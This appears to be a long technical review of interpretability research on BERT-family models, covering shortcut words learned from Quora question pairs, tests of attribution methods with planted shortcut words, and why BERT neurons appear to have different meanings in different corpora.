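### What BERT picks up from a few Quora pairs

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, used Shapley values to study what BERT and RoBERTa learn from very little training data. They fine-tuned both models on at most 1% of a corpus, then tested them on the same corpus and on a different one. For paraphrases, they trained the models on QQP and also tested them on pairs from Twitter. They did the same with film reviews and with SNLI, a corpus of sentence pairs labelled for inference. The table gives the accuracy of the models trained on QQP, averaged over five runs.

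| QQP pairs used in training | BERT on QQP (%) | RoBERTa on QQP (%) | BERT on Twitter (%) | RoBERTa on Twitter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.8 | 44.4 | 18.9 |
| About 36 | 65.3 | 66.3 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| About 180 | 69.8 | 71.6 | 86.3 | 82.3 |
| About 360 | 73.7 | 76.8 | 86.7 | 83.5 |
| About 1,800 | 79.1 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 85.7 |
| About 3,600 | 80.2 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 85.8 |

Some of the early gains do not come from recognising paraphrases. RoBERTa's Twitter score rises from 18.9% to 81.1% after training on 36 Quora pairs. These figures exactly match the shares of paraphrases and non-paraphrases in the Twitter test, because the model went from calling every pair a paraphrase to calling none a paraphrase. On QQP, always answering "not duplicate" scores 63.2%, and the models beat that by only two or three points after training on 36 pairs.

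To see which words lay behind the answers, Chen and colleagues computed Shapley values for 1,000 test examples and kept the six most important words of each QQP pair. They then scored how strongly each word w went with each answer y:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log [p(y | w) / p(y)]

The probabilities come from counting words across all the lists of six. A word scores high if it appears often in those lists, and mainly when the model gives answer y.

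Before fine-tuning, the words most strongly associated with "duplicate" were mostly punctuation, small words such as "in" and "of", and the markers BERT adds to its input. After about 1,800 training pairs, the top ten included "best", "trump", "india", "life", "your", "sex" and the two pieces BERT splits "Quora" into. The list for "not duplicate" contained the question mark, "what", "how", "why" and several other common words.

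The new words for "duplicate" are recognisably subjects that were popular on Quora in late 2016. The scores don't establish that BERT had learned to answer "duplicate" whenever a question mentions Trump or India. "Donald trump" is among the phrases that often appear in both questions of a duplicate pair, so "trump" may matter because it matches a word in the other question.

Another invented example shows why the scores can't separate these explanations. Both questions in a pair contain "weight". Classifier A gives a 30% chance of a duplicate when at least one "weight" is hidden, and 70% when both are visible. Classifier B gives 30% with neither visible, 50% with one and 70% with both. The Shapley value of each "weight" is 20 points for both classifiers. Yet A's estimate rises only when the word is visible in both questions, while B's rises by 20 points for each visible "weight", as in the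 linear classifiers that never compare the questions. Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that word scores in general do not reveal interactions between parts of the input. Those interactions matter here because identifying duplicates requires comparing the two questions.

### Stop words and overlap

Chen and colleagues conclude that models trained on a few examples gain accuracy by using stop words and shallow patterns such as word overlap. Most of their evidence comes from datasets other than question pairs. For example, a BERT model trained on nine film reviews reached 60% accuracy while relying on very common words to recognise negative reviews. With about a hundred reviews, it relied on words like "bad" and "worst" instead.

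The same claim is harder to assess on QQP. The formula multiplies by word frequency, so it already favours common words. Also, "how" and "why" are stop words, but they are relevant to the task, since asking how something happened differs from asking why.

The evidence that classifiers rely on word overlap is more indirect. Chen and colleagues compared the distribution of important words with that of words in the training examples, and found the closest match on SNLI for the label "entailment", meaning that one sentence follows from the other. Earlier work had found that models use overlap to predict this label, and Chen and colleagues take their result as confirmation. But they counted single words and did not measure overlap. The PAWS experiments are much better evidence that BERT relies on shared words after training on QQP, because its predictions failed when the word order changed.

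They also found that important words resembled the training text more closely on SNLI and QQP than on film reviews, and inferred that models pick up patterns in sentence pairs more easily. Length could explain part of this difference, because a list containing a quarter of a text is bound to resemble it. Six words are at least a quarter of a typical QQP pair, while the ten they kept from each film review are less than 4% of the review.

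### Shapley values for the corpus itself

Theron also used Shapley values on QQP, but to explain a decision-tree classifier rather than a language model. He trained LightGBM, a program that combines many small trees, to predict Quora's labels using only surface measures of each pair. These included the numbers of shared words and shared synonyms, the mean length, a readability score and the number of single-character edits needed to turn one question into the other.

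The classifier reached an AUC of about 0.8, meaning a random duplicate scores higher than a random non-duplicate about 80% of the time. The Shapley values showed that shared words and synonyms contributed most clearly, while shorter questions and fewer edits also contributed. Each measure is weak on its own. The number of shared words, for example, has a correlation of only 0.21 with the label on QQP, compared with 0.33 on a corpus of news sentences.

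These results show what information is available in the corpus. LightGBM could use only the measures Theron gave it, so the scores divide its predictions among those measures alone. BERT receives words and may use different information to reach the same answers. In the same paper, the distance between vectors from the language model all-mpnet-base-v2 gave an AUC of 0.81 on QQP. This is nearly equal to LightGBM's AUC, but it doesn't show that the two programs work alike.

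In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) show that the patterns that predict labels in a corpus can differ greatly from those a classifier uses. They had a language model propose surface patterns in MultiNLI, another inference corpus, and write a small automated test for each. They kept ten patterns that reliably predicted a label. Then they had a language model edit examples to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and measured whether the classifier's prediction changed.

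BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The one pattern neither model used had "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other. It multiplied the odds of the label "contradiction" by ten, but removing it had no reliable effect on either model. A strong correlation in the corpus is therefore a reason to test whether a model uses a pattern, but doesn't establish that it does.

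Edits can also fail to show that a model relies on a word. On two sets of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 words and phrases that predicted the label and found that BERT used none of them. But an edit that removes "terrible" and keeps the review negative must leave or add other negative language, so the prediction would stay the same even if BERT relied heavily on words like "terrible". Ravuru and Srivastava also tested only one training run on these reviews.

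### Planting a shortcut to see whether the scores find it

Nobody knows for certain which words BERT uses on QQP, so attribution methods can't be checked against a known answer there. Bastings and colleagues created known answers by planting shortcuts in two sets of film reviews and a set of Wikipedia comments. They inserted invented words that didn't occur in the data into copies of real examples, and set the label according to the inserted words. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.

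In the simplest version, one invented word determined the label. In another, that word determined the label only if a particular second word was also present. In the hardest, two words were always present and their order determined the label. Models trained on the altered data correctly classified at least 99.7% of new examples with planted words, while models trained on the original data correctly classified 50%. The models trained on the altered data must therefore have been using the planted words, and a good attribution method should rank those words highest.

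The table shows the average share of planted words that each method put there, for reviews of about 20 words, roughly the length of a QQP pair. The two gradient rows differ only in how they reduce a word's list of sensitivities to a single score.

| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: two words | BERT: order | LSTM: one word | LSTM: two words | LSTM: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
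| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

For BERT, the length of the gradient vector identified nearly every planted word, while the average of the vector's components missed more than half, presumably because positive and negative values cancel. For the LSTM, vector length identified only about half the words in the two-word shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are large. They did not test Shapley values.

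*DBR* (2025), which describes a way to make classifiers less dependent on shortcuts, shows why the choice of method matters in practice. It identifies shortcut words as those with the highest scores from integrated gradients, but in the planted tests, a different version of integrated gradients often missed the shortcut in BERT. Even with a perfect method, the highest-scoring word may not be a shortcut, since it may be important to the prediction for good reason.

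The planted words were also unusually easy to learn, because they predicted the label perfectly and appeared in a sixth of the training data. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) tested a shortcut closer to an accidental quirk. They put one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training set, but accuracy still fell by an average of 33 points when the name in a test review pointed to the wrong label.

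LIME distinguished the planted names from random names well, and integrated gradients did worse. Eshuijs and colleagues also developed a method based on GPT-2's attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between words. They looked for heads whose output directly favoured one label, then traced that output back to its source words. This method separated the names more clearly than LIME and needed one run of the model instead of 3,000. Switching off the heads it identified reduced the loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6 in the model they tested. Training can therefore leave a shortcut in identifiable parts of a model, at least when the shortcut is a name.

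### Would anyone notice an unsuspected shortcut?

In both experiments, the researchers knew which words to look for. Someone studying a QQP classifier without that knowledge has to decide which words in a list of important ones shouldn't be there. They would notice an invented word more easily than "India" or "best", which look like ordinary parts of a question.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation with images. They trained some models to rely on a planted signal, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, and others to ignore it. When they showed a tagged X-ray of a hand to a model that relied on the tag, the highlighted areas had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with a map that marked only the tag. For models that ignored the tag, the similarity was still 0.46 to 0.61, so a user who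 saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded that such a model relied on it.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants who were not warned of a planted signal gave defective models a median rating of 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations made people somewhat warier but did not lead them to reject the models. Among those who were warned, only one method brought the median down to 2. It requires the user to name a concept in advance and then measures how much the model depends on it.

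*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, concluding that some explanations may be effective even when the user doesn't know the signal. Neither result transfers directly to text, where a reader can at least recognise each highlighted item as a word. But the hospital tag is also easy to notice, while most of the words common in Quora questions are not.

An unexpected word near the top of an importance ranking may also be an accident of one training run. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compares pairs of classifiers built from the same pre-trained model and trained on the same data, but with different random starting values in their final layers. The two versions nearly always gave the same answers, but the words ranked as most important often differed. Averaged over four datasets and four models, the Jaccard index between their top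 quarters of words was only 0.56 for integrated gradients and 0.65 for Shapley values.

The paper also compares each trained classifier with a copy whose final layers contained random numbers. For integrated gradients, the index was 0.50, almost as high as between two trained classifiers. For Shapley values, it dropped to 0.29, so those scores depended on what the final layers had learned. This somewhat supports using Shapley values for QQP, but a word that matters in only one of several training runs is weak evidence about the corpus.

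### Quirks that are not words

All these methods divide a prediction among the words in the classifier's input. They cannot give any word a score for how often a question occurs in QQP or how many neighbours it shares with another question, because these are properties of the whole corpus and do not appear in the text of a pair.

A text classifier can learn how often questions recur indirectly, through their wording. If it had done so with questions about losing weight, attribution would give "weight" a high score. The score would correctly reflect the word's influence, but a reader would probably take it as evidence that the classifier had understood the topic or relied on a shared word. To discover that the score came from frequency, the reader would have to count how often those questions occur in the training data.

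Theron's analysis has the same limitation, since his measures did not include the number of occurrences or shared neighbours. If he had given these to LightGBM as inputs, the Shapley values could have shown their effect. Unlike word scores, the tests in *UNMASK* can express relations between two sentences, such as overlap. But each test examines one example at a time, and Ravuru and Srivastava say their method can't detect patterns in the distribution of the data.

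Tracing a prediction back to the training data is more promising. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) proposes finding the training examples that most influenced a prediction, then scoring the words in them. This can expose a pattern that the test example does not contain. On QQP, the method might return a dozen training pairs that all include the same question about weight loss, which would at least prompt someone to count how often that question occurs. Shared neighbours would be harder to spot, because the pairs that connect two questions may not be among the most influential.

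## One BERT neuron with a different apparent meaning in each corpus

Unlike the classifiers in the previous section, the BERT model that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined was not trained on Quora questions. Devlin, Chang and colleagues report in *BERT* (2018) that it was trained on about 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia. If one of its neurons seems to respond specifically to a typical Quora subject, training on Quora can't be the reason.

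### Ranking 624,712 sentences

Bolukbasi and colleagues fed BERT 624,712 sentences, one at a time. About 402,000 came from Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a large collection of online books that contains a lot of fiction. The rest were questions from QQP and sentences from QNLI. The QNLI sentences also come from Wikipedia, so QQP was the only one of the four corpora with a kind of text BERT had not trained on.

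They scored each sentence by the dot product of its final-layer CLS embedding with a neuron or direction, then ranked the sentences within each corpus and looked at the top ten.

Ranking each corpus separately is the main difference from the usual procedure, in which a researcher describes the neuron from one convenient corpus. The model, the neuron and the formula stay the same from one ranking to the next, so any difference between the descriptions must come from the sentences or from the people reading them.

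### What neuron 221 seems to detect

The clearest example in the paper is neuron 221. In QQP, its top-activating sentences are questions about what songs mean, like "What is the meaning behind the song X?" Someone who saw only QQP would probably conclude that the neuron detects such questions.

The top sentences for neuron 221 begin with a date in QNLI and describe characters handling objects in BookCorpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues do not name a pattern for the BookCorpus sentences, so this is only one possible description of them.

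These descriptions differ in kind, since one is a topic, another is a way of opening a sentence, and the last is a type of event in a story. A sentence that opens with a date and describes a battle has no obvious connection to the meaning of a song.

BERT could still be tracking a broader property that all these sentences share and that people don't notice. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that such neurons encode something far more complex than the single, simple concept they seem to. But thirty sentences are too few to work out what that is, and nothing in any single list suggests that a more complex explanation is needed.

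The Quora list is accurate for Quora's questions, but the sentences from Wikipedia and books contradict the broader claim that neuron 221 encodes song meanings.

### How the annotators judged the lists

One neuron could be an odd case, and researchers who look for a striking example tend to find one. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore collected sets of ten sentences from 25 neurons, 33 random directions, and 29 random samples of a corpus. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not how the researchers had selected them.

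Knowing the corpus helps an annotator ignore what all its sentences have in common. Ten questions in a row would be a striking pattern in a novel but not in QQP, which is made up of questions. Hiding how the sentences were selected matters because an annotator who expects neurons to be meaningful might try harder to find a theme in a neuron's sentences than in a random set.

The random sets measure how readily people see patterns in unsorted sentences. Without them, a high rate of patterns for neurons could just reflect the annotators' imagination. The random directions test whether neurons are any easier to interpret than arbitrary mixtures of neurons.

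A random direction really is a mixture. If v has length 1, the squares of its 768 numbers add up to 1:

v₁² + v₂² + … + v₇₆₈² = 1

The average square is therefore 1/768, and a typical number in v has a size of about 1/√768, or 0.036. Such a direction is almost perpendicular to every neuron's axis, at an angle of roughly 88 degrees. Unless a few neurons vary much more than the rest, no single neuron has much influence on how the direction ranks the sentences.

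### Neurons and random directions did equally well

The annotators found patterns in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the random sets. These percentages correspond to 20, 27 and 4 sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues also give separate counts for QQP, which the table combines with the overall figures to show the results for the other corpora.

| Source of the ten sentences | All four corpora | QQP | Other three corpora |
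|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 20 of 25 | 3 of 5 | 17 of 20 |
| Random direction | 27 of 33 | 10 of 10 | 17 of 23 |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 24 |

On QQP, the random directions look more readable than the neurons, because all ten random-direction sets had a pattern, compared with three of the five neuron sets. These numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If the two sets without a pattern were distributed at random among the fifteen, both would be neuron sets about one time in ten. In the other corpora, neurons did slightly better than random directions.

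Annotators found no pattern in any of the five random sets from QQP, even though Quora's questions share many topics and openings. Apparently, ten questions drawn at random are too varied to show a pattern, and similar questions only end up together when they are ranked. Five sets is a small sample, though. Even if annotators saw patterns in 40% of such sets, they would find none in five sets about 8% of the time.

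In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks store information, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the BERT paper gives no confidence intervals. A standard formula gives 95% intervals of about 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. The gap between ranked and random sentences is clearly real. The near tie between neurons and random directions is much less certain, because neurons could be almost 20 percentage points more readable than random directions and still produce a result like this one by chance.

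Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that a neuron shows an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. If about 80% of lists have a pattern, a neuron will have a pattern in around 3.2 of its four lists on average. Most lists with a pattern therefore showed a new one, though some neurons showed the same pattern in more than one corpus.

Some of that agreement may come from the choice of corpora, since QNLI also contains sentences from Wikipedia. If those two corpora always agreed when both had a pattern, and no other pair did, a neuron would have between 2.4 and 2.6 distinct patterns on average, depending on how often both had one. The published average fits this extreme case, but it would also fit others.

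### What readable random directions imply

Going by these results, an obvious theme in a neuron's ten top-activating sentences is no reason to think that the neuron is special, because a random direction produces a theme about as often (the two rates are 0.80 and 0.82). The difference between 0.80 and 0.14, however, is good evidence that BERT's embeddings place similar sentences near the same end of a direction, whether or not the direction is a neuron.

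Readable lists are probably easy to get from this kind of embedding, so a readable list is not enough to show that BERT has a direction dedicated to a concept. If it were enough, most random directions would have to be dedicated to concepts, and the number of random directions is unlimited, while there are only 768 neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the readable lists to the geometry of BERT's embeddings and the narrow range of sentences in each corpus.

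Random directions also have themes, so a theme does not distinguish neurons from other directions. The descriptions could still be true, because BERT could in principle store real concepts in most directions. Comparing corpora tests this, since a concept tied to a direction should appear at the top of the list in any corpus with enough examples of it. The changing themes show that many descriptions fail on other text.

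Researchers have since used random baselines to check newer tools. For example, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that patterns extracted from a network with random weights can score close to those from a trained one.

### Conflicting results from image networks

Similar experiments on image classifiers had already produced conflicting results. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random directions, using one network trained on handwritten digits and another trained on photographs. Images that activated one unit might share a round lower stroke, while those for a random direction might share a loop at the lower left. The researchers found both kinds of similarity equally meaningful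 and concluded that the information lies in the whole space of activations, not in individual units.

Their evidence was example images that they judged themselves. Bolukbasi and colleagues' version of the finding is more convincing because they added the hidden conditions and the random sets.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter test in *Network Dissection*. They took a layer of 256 units from a network that recognises places. For each unit, they marked the parts of the images where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and measured how much these overlapped with regions that people had labelled with nearly 1,200 concepts, such as lamps or particular textures. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded a fixed threshold.

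They then replaced the units with random mixtures, using a rotation Q. If f(x) is the layer's activations for an image x, and g is the rest of the network, the rotated activations are r = Qf(x). Undoing the rotation recovers exactly what the rest of the network needs:

g(Qᵀr) = g(f(x))

The rotated layer therefore contains the same information and allows the same predictions. But in this network, its units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did.

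The studies may have reached different conclusions because they defined a match differently. Bau and colleagues required a unit to match a concept from a fixed list across a large, labelled collection of images. The annotators of BERT's sentences could name any pattern, and it had to fit only ten sentences. A random direction could easily pass the BERT test but fail the stricter image test. If so, a stricter test might also reveal a difference between neurons and random directions in BERT.

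The networks differ too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains that individual units have a special status in some parts of a network but not in others. In the image network, an activation function changes each unit's number separately, for instance by replacing negative numbers with zero, which encourages useful concepts to line up with single units. Word embeddings have no such step, so a developer could rotate them and adjust the next weights to compensate without changing the output.

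BERT's final embedding is closer to the word embeddings in that no activation function acts on it directly, although a last normalisation step does rescale each of the 768 positions separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* typically reserves the word "neuron" for units with a special status, so neuron 221 might not qualify. Bolukbasi and colleagues thus looked for readable neurons in a part of BERT where there was little reason to expect them. Their result doesn't rule out more meaningful neurons inside BERT's layers, where activation functions do apply.

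### How far the result extends

The 25 neurons all come from one model and are about 3% of the 768 in its final embedding. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied only the model's last layer closely and looked informally at layers 2 and 7. Last layers may be unusual. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), directions found by a more elaborate method were much more readable than neurons or random directions in a language model's early layers, but hardly more readable in its final layer. A tie in BERT's final layer is therefore weak evidence about its earlier layers.

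The CLS embedding is also an awkward choice for a model without fine-tuning. During its original training, BERT had to predict from the CLS vector whether the second of two stretches of text really followed the first. Devlin and colleagues warn that this makes the vector "not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning". Moreover, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave BERT single sentences rather than the two stretches of text used in that training.

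*Universal Text Representation from BERT* (2019) gives the warning some support. In its tests, averaging the vectors of all the tokens worked better than using the CLS vector in every category of task. Still, the CLS vector can't be meaningless, because the annotators found patterns in most of the ranked lists. The experiment with CLS embeddings can't show whether neurons in averaged vectors would keep the same theme across corpora more or less often.

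It also doesn't show what BERT uses neuron 221 for. No later layer takes the final CLS vector as input, and the released model uses it only to predict whether two texts belong together. Testing whether the neuron matters even for that would require changing its activation and checking whether the prediction changes.

Reading only the top ten sentences also leaves out how the other sentences score. In Quora, for example, it doesn't show how many other song questions score low, or how many unrelated questions score nearly as high as the song questions at the top. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that reading only the top sentences contributes to the illusion, in addition to the choice of corpus. The sentences with the most negative scores, which also go unread, could follow a pattern of their own. Counting sets with a pattern also treats vague and precise themes alike, so it could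 miss neurons whose themes are sharper than those of random directions.

The song questions in QQP look like one template with different titles filled in, which may explain why neuron 221 seems to be about songs there. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test this by, for example, removing templated questions from QQP and ranking the rest again. Their counts also suggest that Quora's templates can't fully explain why neurons appear meaningful, since neurons had readable lists in 17 of 20 sets from the other corpora, where those templates don't occur. Neuron 221 itself seems to be about something in nearly every corpus. Wikipedia has stock phrasing of its own, such as opening a sentence with a date.

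## Why the apparent meaning depends on the corpus

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why a BERT neuron can seem to be about songs in one corpus and dates in another. Each corpus occupies its own part of BERT's embedding space, nearby sentences in that space tend to be alike, and annotators sometimes see a pattern where there is none. Other researchers have suggested instead that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, and that each corpus contains examples of only one.

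### Each corpus has its own region

Bolukbasi and colleagues mapped sentence embeddings from the four corpora with UMAP, a program that arranges points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. Sentences from different corpora fell in largely different areas. The map alone would be weak evidence, because reducing 768 dimensions to two can exaggerate such gaps. But a linear support vector machine, which works on the full embeddings, could also separate the corpora. It separates two corpora using a single direction w and a threshold b, and assigns a sentence with embedding x to one of them if x · w is greater than b.

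Much of this separation may reflect the kind of text rather than its topic. Quora's questions are short and nearly always end in a question mark, while novels are full of dialogue and the past tense. Encoding the kind of text would also have helped BERT during training, when it had to predict whether two passages belonged together.

A sentence's score along a direction v has one part that depends on its corpus and another that depends on the sentence. If m is the average embedding of the corpus, then

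x · v = m · v + (x − m) · v

The first term shifts the score of every sentence in the corpus by the same amount, so the ranking depends only on the second term, which measures how far a sentence lies from the corpus average in the direction of v. A top-activating sentence is therefore extreme for its corpus, but its activation may be ordinary for another corpus.

Bolukbasi and colleagues reported only 38% overlap between the activation ranges of the top ten sentences from different corpora. Where two ranges don't overlap, every sentence on one list scores higher than every sentence on the other. If a researcher had combined those two corpora before ranking, none of the sentences on the lower list would have reached the top ten, and the researcher would have missed their theme.

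### An invented case with songs and coats

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and two small corpora each cover three topics. All sentences on a topic have the same embedding. The table gives each topic's score along the direction (0.6, 0.8).

| Corpus | Topic | Position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | What a song means | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
| Questions | Examinations | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
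| Questions | Losing weight | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Novels | Putting on a coat | (−2, 1) | −0.4 |
| Novels | Conversation | (−4, 0) | −2.4 |
| Novels | Weather | (−3, −1) | −2.6 |

Researchers who read their ranked lists correctly will conclude that the direction encodes songs if they rank the questions, and coats if they rank the novels. But the coat sentences score lower than every question in the table, including those about losing weight, so it would be odd to say that the direction responds to coats.

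The winning topics, songs and coats, have only one thing in common here, which is that each scores 1.4 above the average for its own corpus. That average is 3.4 for the questions and −1.8 for the novels. The song questions are much closer to the weight-loss questions (a distance of 2.2) than to the coat sentences (6.3).

The choice of direction hardly matters either. Along this tiny model's two neurons, (1, 0) and (0, 1), songs still come first among the questions and coats first among the novels. This is one way random directions could have themes as readable as those of neurons, as they did for the annotators of BERT's sentences.

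### Concepts with and without a direction

The example assumes that BERT places sentences on the same topic near each other. If BERT scattered them, the top ten sentences along a direction would be a mix of topics. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a concept can be represented in the embedding space.

A global concept has the same direction everywhere. Length would be a global concept if moving along v led to longer sentences among questions, novels and encyclopedia articles alike. A dataset-level concept has a direction only within the region of one corpus. In the invented example, moving along (0.6, 0.8) leads towards song questions in one region but towards coats among the novels.

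A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction of its own. Suppose the questions also include some about internet memes, at (3, 2.5), halfway between songs and examinations. Their score along any direction is the average of the scores for songs and examinations, so at least one of those topics always scores as high or higher. Someone who reads only the top of each list would never find the meme questions, even though they form a cluster.

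In a space with 768 dimensions, a cluster can stick out in far more directions, so fewer clusters will be hidden like this. The distinction still matters because calling something a direction is a stronger claim than calling it a cluster. If songs have a direction, a sentence further along it should have more to do with songs, which may not be true of sentences beyond a cluster.

### Counting tokens along a neuron

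Nobody can list every concept in a corpus, so Bolukbasi and colleagues used tokens, which a program can count. They divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation, from lowest to highest, and counted how often a given token occurred in each group. They then checked whether its frequency consistently rose or consistently fell from each group to the next.

Some tokens will pass this test by luck. Five different frequencies can occur in 5! = 120 orders, of which one rises throughout and one falls throughout. If the order were random, the chance of passing would be

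2 / 5! = 2 / 120 = 1 / 60, or about 1.7%

In QQP, 27.8% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady change, almost 17 times the chance rate. When Bolukbasi and colleagues required a steady change in all four corpora, only 1.9% passed. Among the regularities that a researcher could find by studying Quora questions, nearly 14 would therefore fail in at least one other corpus for every one that held in all four.

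The 1.9% is still far above chance. A pair could rise in one corpus and fall in another and still count, so the chance of passing in all four by luck is

(2 / 5!)⁴ = (1 / 60)⁴ = 1 / 12,960,000

That comparison is too generous because it assumes frequencies within a corpus are in random order. If the other corpora had pass rates like QQP's and were unrelated to one another, about 0.6% of pairs would pass in all four (0.278⁴). The observed rate is about three times that.

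The direction of the changes is better evidence that some global concepts exist. About 0.8% of pairs rose in every corpus and another 0.8% fell in every corpus. Together, these make up more than four-fifths of the pairs that passed in every corpus. If the corpora were unrelated, only one in eight of those pairs would have changed in the same direction each time. BERT seems to have a few directions along which a token becomes steadily more common in all four kinds of text tested.

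However, a token is a crude proxy for a concept. "Song" may refer to a bird's song, and "the" may become more common because sentences get longer. The test also covers the whole corpus, not just the extreme end shown in a list of top-activating sentences. If the five groups were equal in size, the highest would contain about 33,000 Quora questions, of which the researcher reads ten. A token can become steadily more common across the groups and still be absent from those ten.

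### Similar sentences lie close together

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured clustering with a locality score, which is higher when related sentences lie close together in the embedding space. The score for QQP was 0.012, compared with a baseline of 0.003. This fourfold difference is evidence that similar sentences tend to cluster, but both scores are small, and they do not show that BERT sorts Quora's questions neatly by subject.

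A raised score also can't show that a concept is only a local cluster, because sentences arranged along a dataset-level direction may lie close together, which can also raise the score.

Another problem with QQP is that questions with similar meanings tend to have similar wording. An embedding that recorded only the words would still place the near-copies about losing weight close together. Measuring how much of the clustering depends on meaning would require comparing the distances between questions that mean the same thing in different words with the distances between questions that use the same words to mean different things, like the pairs in PAWS.

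### Questions at the edge of the corpus

The most distant 1% of QQP's sentences, about 1,640 unusual questions, supply 48% of the top activations in the lists. If distance made no difference, they would supply about 1%.

Their advantage follows from the formula for the score. The part that determines the ranking can also be written as

(x − m) · v = |x − m| cos θ

where v has length 1, |x − m| is the sentence's distance from the corpus average and θ is the angle between x − m and v. A question twice as far from the average needs only half the cosine to get the same score. Distant questions can therefore reach the top ten along many directions, including some that point well away from them.

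Many of these outliers contain nested quotation marks. Some people write that way, but the marks could also come from the file format. Programs that save tables as text often enclose a field in quotation marks and double any marks inside it, and a careless conversion leaves the extra marks in the text. In that case, BERT received text that no user typed. An annotator who saw several such questions on one list might reasonably have named the quotation marks as the pattern.

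The illusion remained after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the outliers, so a small amount of strange or damaged text could not have produced all the misleading lists. Other questions took their place at the ends of the directions, and these also had themes that did not carry over to other corpora.

### How much annotators contribute

Because the annotators found patterns in about 14% of the random sets, some of those they found in the ranked lists are probably imaginary too. A rough calculation gives an idea of how many. Let t be the share of neuron lists with a real pattern, and suppose that annotators always notice a real pattern and see a false one in 14% of the other lists. Since they reported patterns for 80% of the neuron lists,

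t + 0.14 (1 − t) = 0.80

which makes t about 0.77. False patterns would then account for only about three of the 80 percentage points. Even if annotators saw patterns in 31% of random sets, the upper end of the uncertainty in that figure, t would still be about 0.71. This makes annotator error the least important of the three causes.

The calculation does not account for describing a real pattern too narrowly, such as saying that the neuron responds to songs when it responds to any short question that mentions a title. Random sets cannot measure this error because they contain no real pattern to misdescribe.

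### Neurons that respond to several things

A neuron might also have different themes in different corpora because it really responds to all of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, call neurons polysemantic if they respond to several unrelated things that are each easy to understand. Their example is a neuron in an image network that responds to cats' heads, cats' paws and the fronts of cars.

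*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, which are the messages browsers send to websites. Someone who ranked sentences from novels by how strongly they activate it would probably think it was a dialogue neuron, and someone who did the same with scientific papers would think it was a citation neuron. The apparent meaning of BERT's neurons also depends on the corpus in this way.

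*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the conflicting interpretations in the BERT result to "subtle polysemanticity". *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) similarly describes the BERT units as "more polysemantic general neurons" and contrasts them with neurons that help predict one particular word.

The word "polysemantic" describes a neuron's behavior without specifying the cause. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is one possible cause. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Because these combinations overlap, a single neuron helps represent many features.

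Bricken and colleagues give a small example in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without superposition. Four situations, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and each has a different correct next word. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always guesses between two words. The usual measure of error in training language models is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right word, so the two arrangements cost

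neuron on for A only: ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

neuron on for A and B: ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The model whose neuron combines situations A and B has the lower error, even if the two have nothing in common. BERT was also trained to predict words, so similar pressures may have acted on it.

### Polysemanticity or position

Polysemanticity and the position of the corpora would lead to different activation strengths. If neuron 221 responds to songs, dates and the handling of objects, sentences on each theme should activate it strongly compared with English text in general. If the themes depend only on position, the sentences that activate it most in one corpus may activate it less than ordinary sentences from another, like the coats in the invented case.

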